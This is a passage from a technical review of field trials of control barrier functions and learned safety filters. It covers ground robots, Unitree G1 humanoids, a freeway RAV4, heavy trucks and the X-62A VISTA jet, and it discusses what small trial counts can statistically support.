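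The robot made ten runs with each method among randomly placed obstacles, with all computation on board. It succeeded in all ten with ORN-CBF, and in two, four and seven with three planners that looked one second ahead. Chance is very unlikely to explain the lead over the two weaker planners. It could explain the lead over the third, because if the two methods were equally good, all three failures would occur in the planner's runs about one time in ten.

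A simpler version, in which the network learned h directly, also succeeded in all ten runs. That version lacks the built-in guarantee that the safe set excludes every observed obstacle, so these trials give no evidence that the guarantee made a difference.

The barrier value occasionally fell slightly below zero, which the safety theorem rules out when its assumptions hold. Derajić and colleagues attribute this to model mismatch and measurement noise, and say a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions. They assume that nothing in the surroundings moves, and they exclude the case of an object suddenly appearing from behind another. They also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, which spun continuously so that its four laser distance sensors could map the room. A separate computer did the calculations. The quadcopter avoided its obstacles, but they don't report how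 many flights it made.

A year later, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) addressed moving obstacles in *VertexCBF*, training a network on the motion of a robot relative to one pedestrian. The state has five numbers: the pedestrian's two position coordinates, the pedestrian's heading, and the speeds of the robot and the pedestrian, each up to 1.5 m/s. The model treats the robot as an ideal wheeled vehicle and assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking in a straight line at a steady speed. The test machine was a delivery robot with stereo cameras and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its planner ignored pedestrians, so the filter alone had to avoid them. In ten trials, one or two people deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it never hit anyone.

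In the run that they show in detail, h again became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed. Derajić and colleagues list several causes:

- The robot steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so its tyres slip in every turn.
- Its motors do not follow commands instantly.
- Its perception is noisy and slightly late.
- The filter holds each command until the next update.

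The researchers had trained the network with the robot and the pedestrian each 5 centimetres larger in radius than in reality, and this margin absorbed the errors. The margin is thin, because if the two move towards each other at 1.5 m/s each, they cover the combined 10 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second.

The slack variable in the quadratic program could also have caused the dips. They argue that infeasibility was not the cause, because the slack ensures that the program always has a solution. But a command that uses the slack violates the barrier condition, as they acknowledge in an appendix, and h can then fall below zero even with a perfect model. The network is another possible cause, since 0.16 per cent of the states it classed as safe in their simulated check led to a collision. A record of the slack during each trial would help to separate these causes, which matters because better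 tyres would fix only one of them.

Both studies come from the same group. Derajić's dissertation covers them along with three related methods. He concludes that, in the scenarios he tested, the learned functions prevented collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives, particularly when obstacles moved or the planning horizon was short.

### Humanoids

Humanoids have become a common test platform. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes four recent systems that add safety filters or similar constraints to humanoids. It also reports its own trial, in which a person steers the robot remotely and the filter must let it touch one selected object but keep it away from the rest. Three other studies from 2026 put learned safety components on the Unitree G1, which is 1.32 metres tall, weighs 35 kilograms and has 29 powered joints.

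*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses situations in which no safe action exists, which most barrier theory leaves out. Without using a formula for the robot's motion, one network estimates the worst harm that would follow from each action in each state, measured by how far any part of the robot would enter a protected area. A second network changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm at or below zero. If that is impossible, it shifts the action towards the least harmful one. Zhang and colleagues do not call the result a formal certificate, because the networks only approximate the true values.

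On the real G1 robot, a LiDAR scanned the surroundings ten times a second, and boxes stood in for a person. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a strong push, it fell away from them and landed on its legs and torso, which protected its head and hands. Zhang and colleagues present this as a qualitative demonstration. They give no safety statistics for the hardware and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. They also left out how hard the robot would hit a person and what injury would result.

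The statistics come from simulation, with 4,096 runs for each condition. With the learned filter, the robot stayed out of the protected area in 99.95 per cent of runs when walking and in 85.5 per cent when pushed. A hand-designed barrier on a simplified model achieved 99.95 and 84.5 per cent at its most cautious setting. If the runs were independent, chance could explain the one-point difference. The learned filter's clearer advantage was that the robot walked closer to its commanded speed at the same level of safety.

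*PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) trained a G1 in simulation to dodge balls, with a barrier term in the reward that penalized the robot when a ball approached any part of its body too fast. The robot saw each ball through a depth camera on its head, in an image reduced to 16 by 9 pixels. In the hardware trial, which has the largest sample for a single learned controller in these studies, it dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand from the front. No safety filter checked its commands during use, so the trial tested only the barrier-trained controller.

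This result is impressive robotics, but it is weak evidence that the barrier term helps. In simulation, the same controller dodged 90 per cent of thrown balls, and one trained without the barrier term dodged 86 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not test the second controller on a real robot. They would have needed about 1,000 throws per controller to have a good chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points.

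In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a runtime filter gave the best results, with 97 per cent success using the head camera when the robot started each throw from a standard position. The filter achieved this only because the simulator supplied the ball's exact position, so they could not run it on the hardware. Without the filter, a stronger barrier term in the reward lowered success to 83 per cent. They suggest that the robot could not see the ball well enough to learn what the stronger term required.

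Li's (2026) thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, reports the least favorable results. He trained reachability-based filters, which are closely related to CBFs, to override a G1's walking commands when sensor data indicated danger. One filter used a camera, one a LiDAR and one both, and each had a second version with a network that predicted future observations. He tested all six on the same ten layouts, with a blue bin close to the straight path from start to goal. The robot walked at a little over 0.2 m/s while an external computer ran the networks. Without a filter, it hit the bin every time.

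With the filters trained only in simulation, the robot collided in 25 of 60 runs. The two camera filters accounted for 16 of the collisions. Li then recorded 157 walks while steering the robot by remote control, and trained the filters further on the recordings. In the versions without prediction, the camera filter's collisions fell from eight to five in ten runs, and the LiDAR filter's from three to one. With so few runs, chance could explain either improvement.

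Li's simulated results can be roughly compared with the hardware results, although the real layouts were harder (the unfiltered robot collided in only 49 per cent of simulated runs). The LiDAR filter prevented about 60 per cent of the unfiltered robot's collisions in simulation and 70 per cent on the hardware. The camera filter prevented about 40 per cent in simulation but only 20 per cent on the hardware. Laser distances are probably much the same in a simulator and in a room, whereas images differ in lighting, texture and blur.

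### What ten clean trials support

The formula used earlier for sampled states also applies to independent robot trials. If a robot has a 26 per cent chance of failing in each trial, the chance of ten trials without a failure is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ten clean trials therefore cannot rule out any failure probability below 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, though the true probability may be far lower.

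The rule of three approximates the upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n after n trials without a failure. For ten trials it gives 30 per cent, a little above the exact figure. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure (299 by the exact calculation).

The table gives the results of the exact calculation, extended to samples that include failures, for the hardware trials above. A failure is exceeding the pitch-rate limit for the Segway, an unsuccessful run for ORN-CBF, and contact with the obstacle or ball for the rest.

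| Study | Learned part | Trials | Failures | Upper bound on failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, Segway | Correction to the model | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Derajić and colleagues, ORN-CBF ground robot | Barrier function | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Derajić and colleagues, VertexCBF delivery robot | Barrier function | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Yang and colleagues, dodgeball | Whole controller | 20 | 1 | 22% |
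| Li, LiDAR filter after further training | Safety filter | 10 | 1 | 39% |
| Li, camera filter after further training | Safety filter | 10 | 5 | 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues, pushed humanoid | Controller and filter | Not given | Not given | None |

The dodgeball robot was hit once, but the upper bound on its collision rate is lower than that of either robot with no collisions, because it faced twice as many trials. Having no collisions in a small sample is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

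The time that trials take only partly explains the small samples. At five minutes per trial, including resetting the course, 300 trials take 25 hours, which a laboratory could fit into a week. The resulting 1 per cent bound on the failure rate would still be modest. A delivery robot that had 100 such encounters a day and failed in 1 per cent of them would hit someone about once a day. Approval for a machine that can kill people would require far more hours of testing.

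The calculation also assumes independent trials, but laboratory trials often share a robot, a room and a few volunteers. Li tests each filter on the same ten layouts, which makes the comparison fair but means that his runs cover only ten situations. If a network makes an error at an approach angle that none of the layouts includes, repeating those layouts will not reveal it.

The conditions of a trial can matter even more than the number of trials. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tests a learned barrier in simulation on a simple machine that obeys acceleration commands. The machine never collided in 288 runs that started from rest, so by the rule of three its collision probability from rest is below about 1 per cent. That bound does not apply to starts at speed, from which the machine collided in 47 of 288 runs (16 per cent). The certificate held, since none of the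 187 fast starts inside its safe set ended in a collision. But braking alone would have prevented 22 of the collisions that began outside the set, and a user who relied on the clean record from rest would not have expected them.

### What laboratories leave out

None of these trials involved a machine with the speed and weight of a road vehicle. Li's walking humanoid had a kinetic energy of about 0.7 joules, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 m/s has 75,000 joules. A humanoid is more dangerous when it falls. If its centre of mass is about 0.7 metres up, a 35-kilogram robot releases up to 240 joules, so the fall in FAITH is a better safety test than a slow walk towards a bin.

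Speed also magnifies the errors that small buffers absorbed. If perception is a tenth of a second late, a robot at 1.5 m/s is 15 centimetres further on than its filter assumes, and a car at 30 m/s is 3 metres further on. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, from about 1.1 metres for the delivery robot, whose model uses braking of 1 m/s², to 90 metres for a car at 30 m/s braking at 5 m/s². Sensors that measured a nearby pedestrian well may be much less accurate at 90 metres. The results might still carry over to heavier machines, which can also have better sensors and brakes, but this needs to be tested.

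None of the studies reports trials in rain, fog or snow, with a failed sensor or motor, or over periods long enough to bring wear and gradual change. The Segway's controller sets the motor voltage as a percentage of the battery's, so the same command presumably produces less torque as the battery drains, and three training runs may not capture this effect. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) points out that a four-legged robot's motion also depends on its walking controller, so a reachability filter built for one controller does not readily protect a robot that runs another. Its remedy is a network that adapts to the robot's recent states, commands and observations.

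The people in these trials knew what to expect. The pedestrians in front of the delivery robot were there to intercept it, and a volunteer who is watching a robot may slow down or step aside without meaning to, whereas a child running after a ball will not. The humanoid trials used boxes and a bin in place of people. The dodgeball robot could track a ball only after someone had clicked on the ball in the camera image.

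### Finding failures cheaply

Researchers who work with small robots point out that these robots are the right place for failures to happen. Li's robot walked into a bin 16 times with its camera filters, which produced a finding without leading to an accident investigation. Learning the same thing with a full-size car would have required a test track, a dummy and a good deal of money, and the laboratory would probably have stopped after the first few collisions.

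Failures also carry over to larger machines better than success rates do. *Layered Safety* (2026) compares barrier-based filters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A filter that planned ahead failed all ten trials with a moving obstacle. A faster filter, which reacted from moment to moment, sometimes failed because it did not look far enough ahead and its simple model of the robot ignored the limits on its commands. A combination of the two did best. The percentages apply only to that robot and that obstacle, but a filter that ignores input limits will have problems on a lorry too, for the reasons shown by the stopping car. The negative barrier values on the delivery robot are likewise a useful warning about slip, delay and slack for anyone planning to use a learned barrier on a heavier machine.

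This defence works only if the trials are hard enough to cause failures. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, compared six filters in simulation and argue that researchers should judge humanoid filters by how they fail as well as by how they perform under normal conditions. A laboratory can run similar stress tests on hardware by starting the robot at speed, delaying its sensor data, loosening a wheel or asking the pedestrian to turn back halfway. Ten such trials with four collisions would look worse in a paper's abstract than ten crossings without a collision, but they would teach an engineer more.

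## Trials on roads and test tracks

On a freeway, other drivers brake without warning and pull into the gap that a safety filter is meant to keep open, situations that a laboratory has to stage. Since late 2021, researchers have run barrier-based filters on an ordinary car in Nashville traffic, on a heavy truck on an interstate highway, and on a test-track car whose driver tried to leave his lane. Engineers designed all of these filters by hand, but a few other trials have put learned components on full-size cars.

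### A two-second gap in live traffic

Gunter, Nice and colleagues, in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, drove a 2021 Toyota RAV4 around Nashville in December 2021 and January 2022, mostly on freeways. They replaced the acceleration commands of the car's adaptive cruise control with their own. Their nominal controller held the speed that the driver had set and received no information about the vehicle ahead, so without the filter the car would have driven into any slower vehicle. They chose this crude design to make the filter's contribution easy to see. A trained driver supervised, ready to take over.

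The filter enforced the two-second rule. Let s be the gap to the vehicle ahead, which the car's radar measures, v the car's own speed and v_L the speed of the vehicle ahead. Then

h = s − 2v

The gap changes at the rate v_L − v, and the required distance 2v changes at twice the car's acceleration u. With α(h) = kh, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ (v_L − v)/2 + (k/2)(s − 2v)

Gunter and colleagues set k to 0.1 per second. The filter compared the resulting limit with the cruise control's command twenty times a second and sent the lower of the two. With one input and one constraint, choosing the lower value solves the quadratic program exactly, so the car needed no solver.

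The table applies the formula to a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Speed of vehicle ahead | Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 m/s | 120 m | 60 m | +1.5 m/s² |
| 27 m/s | 90 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 27 m/s | 60 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² |
| 27 m/s | 30 m | −30 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33 m/s | 30 m | −30 m | 0 |

At a gap of 60 metres the car is exactly two seconds behind, so h is zero and the acceleration limit depends only on the speed difference, which gives (27 − 30)/2 = −1.5 m/s². Braking at that rate is just enough, because the gap and the required distance both shrink by 3 metres per second. If braking starts half a second late, the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres while the required distance stays at 60 metres, and the car is 1.5 metres outside its safe set.

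The formula contains no braking limit. If the vehicle ahead were stationary and 60 metres away, the car would have to brake at 15 m/s², harder than an ordinary car can. Strictly, then, h is only a candidate, like the 1.8-second rule that Agrawal and Panagou examined. It can still work in moving traffic, where closing speeds are usually small. A car closing at 3 m/s on a distant vehicle that holds a steady speed starts to slow when the gap is 90 metres and, if the model is right, never has to brake harder than about 0.2 m/s².

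### What the radar recorded

The drives produced 1.9 hours of data with the filter active. Gunter and colleagues divided the data into 106 car-following episodes. Each began when a new vehicle appeared in front and ended when that vehicle left or another took its place. In 51 episodes the gap was at least two seconds at the start, so according to the theorem it should have stayed at least two seconds throughout.

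The car did not always keep the two-second gap. Across episodes that began safely, and the later part of those that began unsafely but recovered the two-second gap, the smallest gap was 1.17 seconds and the largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 metres. These two extremes may have occurred at different moments. A gap of 1.17 seconds is 0.83 seconds too short, and since no shortfall exceeded 8.7 metres, it must have occurred at low speed (10.5 m/s or less), with at most about 12 metres between the vehicles.

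Gunter and colleagues attribute the violations to a combination of errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, and disturbances such as road gradient. Their two programs alone could cause a delay of up to a tenth of a second, and the car's electronics then had to turn the commanded acceleration into braking.

Delay is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall of 8.7 metres, because a half-second delay would produce it only at a closing speed of about 17 m/s. A small, persistent braking error can produce the same shortfall at any closing speed. Suppose the car always brakes e m/s² less than the filter commands. Then h′ = −kh − 2e while the filter is active, and h settles at −2e/k, which is −20e for k = 0.1. An error of 0.1 m/s² puts the car 2 metres outside the safe set, and 0.43 m/s² accounts for the full 8.7 metres. An uncompensated downhill gradient of 1 per cent causes an error of about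 0.1 m/s².

A larger k would shrink these violations. With k = 1, the same 0.1 m/s² would cause a violation of only 20 centimetres. But the filter would not act until the car was 63 metres from the slower vehicle, instead of 90, and would then brake harder. Gunter and colleagues chose k = 0.1 partly for the comfort of the people in the car.

### Cut-ins

The other 55 episodes began with the car already too close because another vehicle had pulled in ahead of it, which happened about once every two minutes.

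A car's controller cannot prevent a violation caused by another driver cutting in close ahead. A barrier condition limits how fast the barrier function h may fall, and the proof relies on h changing continuously as the vehicles move. When a driver pulls in 30 metres ahead, the radar starts measuring the distance to a different vehicle and h drops at once, perhaps from 40 metres to −30. The filter can only change its own car's acceleration, which takes time to affect any distance. Following at a greater distance would leave more room after a cut-in, but it would also make cutting in easier.

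*Safe driving with control barrier functions in mixed autonomy traffic* (Gunter and Work, 2022) treats cut-ins as external disturbances. The theory still provides for recovery, because the barrier condition makes h rise again when it is negative. With k = 0.1, a shortfall of 30 metres shrinks to 11 metres after ten seconds and to 1.5 metres after thirty. On the road, the RAV4 returned to a safe gap after all 55 cut-ins.

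The filter's response depends on the speed of the vehicle that cuts in, as the last two rows of the table show. It brakes behind a slower vehicle but may do nothing behind a faster one, because the gap is already opening. Gunter and colleagues recorded examples of both.

Most such violations are much less dangerous than they look in the data. In the fourth row of the table, the car has only half its required distance, but if it brakes as commanded, the gap shrinks by another 2 metres and then grows. A driver who pulls in a few metres ahead and brakes hard could still make a collision unavoidable, but none of the 55 cut-ins was that severe.

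### A second set of freeway data

Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025), in *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, analysed 1.17 hours of car-following in congested freeway traffic. (The match with the earlier gap of 1.17 seconds is a coincidence.) They again used a time-gap rule, and they tested three properties separately:

- Forward invariance failed. After safe starts, the car came up to 3.4 metres closer than the rule allowed, though 90 per cent of the violations were under 2 metres.
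- Recovery was nearly complete. When a merging vehicle had left the car more than 5 metres short, it was moving back towards the safe set more than 98 per cent of the time.
- The car avoided collisions comfortably. The smallest distance to the vehicle ahead was 11.7 metres.

Gunter and colleagues also compared the commanded acceleration with the car's actual acceleration, and they suspect that the car braked less than the filter specified. If k was again 0.1, an average error of 0.17 m/s² would be enough to explain the 3.4 metres.

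The two studies together contain about three hours of driving without a collision. By the rule of three, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate is below about one an hour. Even that bound somewhat overstates the filter's safety, because in the first study the driver was there to take over in difficult conditions, and the 1.9 hours exclude driving without the filter.

### A truck that passed in simulation

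A heavy truck's brakes are slower and less predictable than a car's. Alan and colleagues tested their filters on an International ProStar+, a full-size tractor unit, without a trailer. The truck received radio data on the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead. The barrier function was the distance to that vehicle minus a required distance, which depended on both vehicles' speeds.

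The researchers first recorded a human driver braking hard, then played the recording back to the truck as if that vehicle were in front of it. This made the runs comparable and removed the risk of a real crash. A physical lead vehicle drove in the next lane to make the result visible. In one of the runs they show, the truck would have hit that vehicle if the two had shared a lane, but they don't identify the controller used.

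In simulation, the plain CBF filter kept the required distance throughout the manoeuvre, whereas the nominal controller did not. On the truck, both failed consistently. In the simulator, the truck accelerated exactly as commanded, but the real brakes responded late, and the truck's acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². When Alan and colleagues fed the recorded differences into the simulator, the plain filter failed there too.

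They then tried the robust version, which adds the margin from input-to-state safety to the barrier condition, and made three runs at each of several settings. With one well-chosen setting, the truck never came closer than the required distance. With some others it did, although the robust theory's weaker guarantee allows those violations. Three successful runs are consistent with a failure probability of up to 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but the earlier runs failed so consistently that the margin probably helped.

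The truck behaved almost identically under two of the settings, yet the theorem gave a strong guarantee for one and a very weak one for the other. A few good runs therefore cannot show how well a controller would protect against a disturbance that did not occur during them.

### On Interstate 75

In *Integrating Safety With Performance in Connected Automated Truck Control*, Alan, He and colleagues (2023) tested a truck of the same model on a public highway. They aimed to save energy while still following other vehicles safely. The nominal controller planned the truck's speed around the hills ahead to avoid wasting fuel accelerating uphill. Two safety controllers, one using radar and the other radio data, each computed an acceleration for following the vehicle in front. The truck applied the lowest of the three commands.

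Choosing the lowest of the controllers' commands works because braking a little more never makes the car-following barrier condition harder to meet, so if any of the commands satisfies the condition, the lowest does too. The transition is also smooth, because control passes between controllers when their commands are equal. A simpler scheme that switched controllers at a fixed time gap caused abrupt jumps in acceleration on the test track.

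However, the researchers used an existing cruise-control design for the safety controllers instead of deriving them from a CBF. The design had performed safely in earlier experiments, and they left the required distance in the theory unspecified. They suggest that suitable settings might make the design provably safe, but they do not prove it. The highway trial therefore tested the structure of a barrier-based filter, but without the proven controller that the theorem requires.

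Alan and colleagues repeated each configuration eight to ten times with a recorded lead vehicle on a closed 3-kilometre loop in Indiana, and made further runs behind a real one. The distance to the vehicle ahead never reached zero, but counting any positive distance as safe is a much easier test than the one the plain filter had failed in the hard-braking experiment. The combination used 18 per cent less energy on average than the radio-based safety controller alone.

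On the highway, a human driver steered and the team changed lanes to avoid conflicts with merging traffic. The energy-saving controller ran for most of the trial. The safety controllers took over in three places, once behind a vehicle outside the experiment. Some vehicles cut in, but the truck did not need to brake for those travelling faster than it. The energy saving was 4.3 per cent.

In a comparison run without the energy-saving controller, the distances from the radar and the radio data differed by up to 3.5 metres, so the truck used the more cautious controller. The satellite positions also jumped twice during that run, without serious consequences. The trial shows that a truck can use this kind of filter in ordinary traffic, but it included no emergency braking, so it gives little evidence about what would happen when the brakes lag by 4 m/s².

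### Steering back into the lane

All of these filters controlled speed. Vörös, Li and colleagues built one for steering in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*. They tested it on a closed test area at 6, 8 and 10 m/s, with a human driver who deliberately tried to steer out of a virtual lane 3.5 metres wide that he could not see. The filter changed his steering only when the car came close to leaving the safe set.

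The safe set was an ellipse of lateral positions and headings, drawn inside the region in which the whole car is within the lane. A car pointing straight ahead can be 85 centimetres from the centre and still be within the lane, but the ellipse allows only about 60.

The car went slightly outside the ellipse in places, but it stayed in the lane. Vörös and colleagues explain that the difference between the two regions absorbed the modelling errors. Their model ignores sideways tyre slip and steering flex, and they say higher speeds would require a better one. The filter kept the sideways acceleration below 2 m/s², so the corrections were gentle.

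### A broken guarantee and a useful filter

On one reading of these results, the guarantee failed. The RAV4, the truck with the plain filter and the lane-keeping car each started inside a safe set and then left it, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have been false on each vehicle. A developer could not honestly tell a buyer that any of them was provably safe in the theorem's sense.

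The results can also be read as a success for the filters. In the first freeway study, a cruise control with no information about the traffic drove for 1.9 hours without hitting anything, which it could not have done without the filter. The lane-keeping filter stopped a driver from deliberately leaving the lane. To someone who wants fewer crashes, these results matter more than whether h was briefly negative.

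Both readings are correct, but the second requires little of the filter. Any commercial adaptive cruise control also avoids the car in front, and Gunter and colleagues did not run the RAV4's own system for comparison. Their trial shows that a barrier filter is much better than no protection, but not that it is better than the system the manufacturer had already installed.

The violations were harmless because the designers had required more distance than they needed. At 30 m/s, a shortfall of 8.7 metres still leaves 51 of the required 60 metres. This suggests a more modest guarantee, in which the engineer defines a safe set with a generous margin and proves that the vehicle never strays outside it by more than a stated amount. But that amount is hard to determine from short trials, because the largest error in a few hours of driving is a poor estimate of the largest error in a year. If an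 engineer had taken the 3.4 metres of the second freeway study as the limit, the first study would have exceeded it by more than 5 metres.

Input-to-state safety gives such a limit if the disturbance has a known bound. Even then, the limit may be too loose to rule out a collision, as it was for the truck. Gunter and colleagues want to model the actuator's delay instead, but this may require information about the vehicle ahead that radar cannot easily provide.

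Three hours of driving cannot establish how often the filter fails to help or how large those failures are. A filter that usually helps may be good enough for a driver-assistance system with an attentive human at the wheel, but the frequency and size of its failures matter a great deal in a vehicle without a driver.

### Learned components on full-size cars

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 100 automated vehicles in live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning managed the vehicles' speed to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves, while a central server supplied information about the traffic further ahead. The test is good evidence that learned speed control can work on a busy highway, but it was not designed to test a barrier or Lyapunov certificate.

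In *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*, Gunter, Bunting and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller on an automated vehicle and used a CBF to filter its commands. Safety then depends on the filter, so a trial mainly shows whether the filter can handle the learned controller's commands, which may differ from those of a simple cruise control.

Two trials by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology come closer to testing a learned safety component. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a neural network on a full-size car. The network turned camera images into steering and acceleration commands, and its last layer, called BarrierNet, was a CBF-QP. The designers wrote the barrier functions and the vehicle model by hand, but the network estimated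 the positions of the car and the obstacles. For each image, it also chose a positive factor that multiplied the barrier's gain. This factor was meant to reduce unnecessary caution in the filter.

The car followed its lane and avoided both parked vehicles and virtual obstacles that the researchers had added to the camera images. The trial therefore tested a learned safety component on a full-size car, but the safety claim depends heavily on the parts that were learned. As the example of the car and the wall showed, too high a gain can require more braking than the vehicle can produce. And if the network places a parked car a metre further away than it is, the quadratic program will keep the wrong distance. Parked cars also don't brake or cut in, so the trial left out the events that caused most trouble in Nashville.

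In the other trial, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, used a learned Lyapunov function on a 2019 Lexus RX 450H. In a simplified form it is

V = d² + c(z)μ²

where d is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, μ is its heading error and z is the camera image. The network chooses the positive weight c(z). A small weight makes the controller concentrate on returning to the centre, and a large one makes it concentrate on pointing along the road.

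Because c depends on the image, V can rise when the light changes even if the car has not moved. The stability proof therefore includes a term for the change in the image, and evaluating it requires a bound on how fast the image can change. Such a bound is hard to justify on a road where the sun can come out from behind a bridge. Wang and colleagues also note that the Lyapunov condition may need slack when it conflicts with the control limits. Even a valid Lyapunov function of this kind would prove only that the car settles towards the centre of the lane, not that it never hits anything.

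In both MIT trials, people chose the mathematical form of the certificate and a network adjusted its parameters. In ORN-CBF, which was tested on a small ground robot, a network learned the whole barrier function, and the Segway used a learned correction to the barrier condition. No published road trial of a full-size vehicle appears to have used either method.

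## Flight trials on full-size aircraft

An aeroplane cannot stop as a car can, so its backup manoeuvre must be one it can sustain, such as turning away and holding its altitude. In September 2024, test pilots flew a fighter jet with a barrier-based filter built around such a turn. Learned controllers have also flown on full-size aircraft, but in separate trials and with other kinds of protection.

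| Aircraft | Flights | Learned part | Proof | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA F-15 | 2006 to 2008 | Corrections to the flight controls, learned in the air | Lyapunov proof that errors stay bounded | Limits that switched the network off; pilot |
| X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 | Since December 2022 | Whole controller, trained in simulation | None reported | Safety trips; safety pilot |
| XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet | July 2023 | Whole controller, trained in simulation | None reported | Limits on speed, altitude and commands; remote pilot |
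| X-62A VISTA | September 2024 | None | Barrier theorem for a simplified model | The filter under test; pilot |

### A turn in reserve

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a filter called Guardrails on the VISTA, a two-seat aircraft that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight-control software (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). To their knowledge, Guardrails was the first CBF-based controller flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

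Two of them had already worked on the problem in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) kept a simulated aircraft clear of other aircraft and of a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. Their proof did not cover limits on the controls, so they tuned the controller until its commands stayed within reasonable bounds. Such tuning is not enough for a crewed jet.

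Guardrails deals with those limits by the backup method described earlier. It controls two things, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the aircraft's lift as a multiple of its weight (the "g" that a pilot feels). At each step the program does the following:

1. It reads the roll rate and load factor that the pilot is asking for.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state. This is a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right, whichever is shorter.
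3. It finds the smallest safety margin at any point along the simulated turn, and checks that the aircraft completes the turn. The result is a single number, h.
4. It computes λ = exp(−β·max(0, h)), where the designer chooses the positive constant β.
5. It sends the aircraft (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup command.

The turn gives an aircraft the equivalent of a stopping distance. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed and g here is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the pilot feels 2 g and the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a geofence needs at least that distance to turn away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. The half-turn takes 37 seconds, so the simulation must cover at least that much time.

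Altitude limits have the same problem. An aircraft at 200 m/s with its nose 30 degrees down loses about 500 metres before a steady 2 g pull brings it level. The states above the altitude floor therefore don't form a safe set, because a diving jet may already be too low to level off before crossing the floor.

The theorem for the blend requires λ to equal 1 at the boundary, where h is zero, so that the backup has full control there. Because the blend does not use the gradient of h, the program solves eight differential equations at each step instead of 72.

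The table shows an invented case. Near the altitude floor, the pilot commands 0.4 g while the backup commands 1.6 g to level off.

| Margin h, in units of 1/β | λ | Load factor sent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.46 g |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.84 g |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.0 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 g |

The backup has a small share of the command even at a margin of 3, so the pilot may feel some resistance well before there is any danger. A larger β would delay the resistance but make it build more abruptly.

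### What the model leaves out

The simulated turn uses eight variables: the roll, pitch and heading angles, the north and east position, the altitude, the roll rate and the load factor. Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a point and set the angle of attack and the sideslip angle to zero. These are the vertical and sideways angles between the nose and the oncoming air. They ignore wind, and they leave out the equation for airspeed because Guardrails does not control airspeed.

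A 20 m/s wind towards the geofence would carry the aircraft about 370 metres closer during the first half of the turn above, before it flies parallel to the fence, and the simulation would not include this drift. Airspeed matters even more, because hard turns slow an aircraft, and if it gets too slow it can no longer hold altitude in a steep turn. Singletary and colleagues mention rapid losses of speed in some of the flights and suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack. Without such limits, the filter could in principle cause a jet to stall while keeping it behind its geofence.

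### Fourteen test points

The team completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In the first kind of test, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick to command far more than 4 g.

The altitude test had a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, about 1,200 metres apart. Starting just under 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When he turned away from the ceiling, λ fell quickly to zero.

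In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary until the filter banked the aircraft and turned it parallel to the fence. He then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but λ was close to 1 by then, so his commands had little effect.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the fence and the floor together. The filter banked the jet to about 60 degrees while commanding between 1 and 3 g, until the pilot took over about 40 seconds later. In a test with all three limits, the bank reached 75 degrees, where a level turn takes 3.9 g, leaving almost none of the 4 g allowance for pulling up from the floor. The longest test was ten minutes of repeated attempts to break the limits.

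Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent. The rate was lower by the strict definition of forward invariance, because the measured load factor exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g in three of the tests they show. This happened because Guardrails enforced the load factor limits by clamping the pilot's command, without using the simulated turn. A pilot who asked for 7 g, for example, got a command of 4 g.

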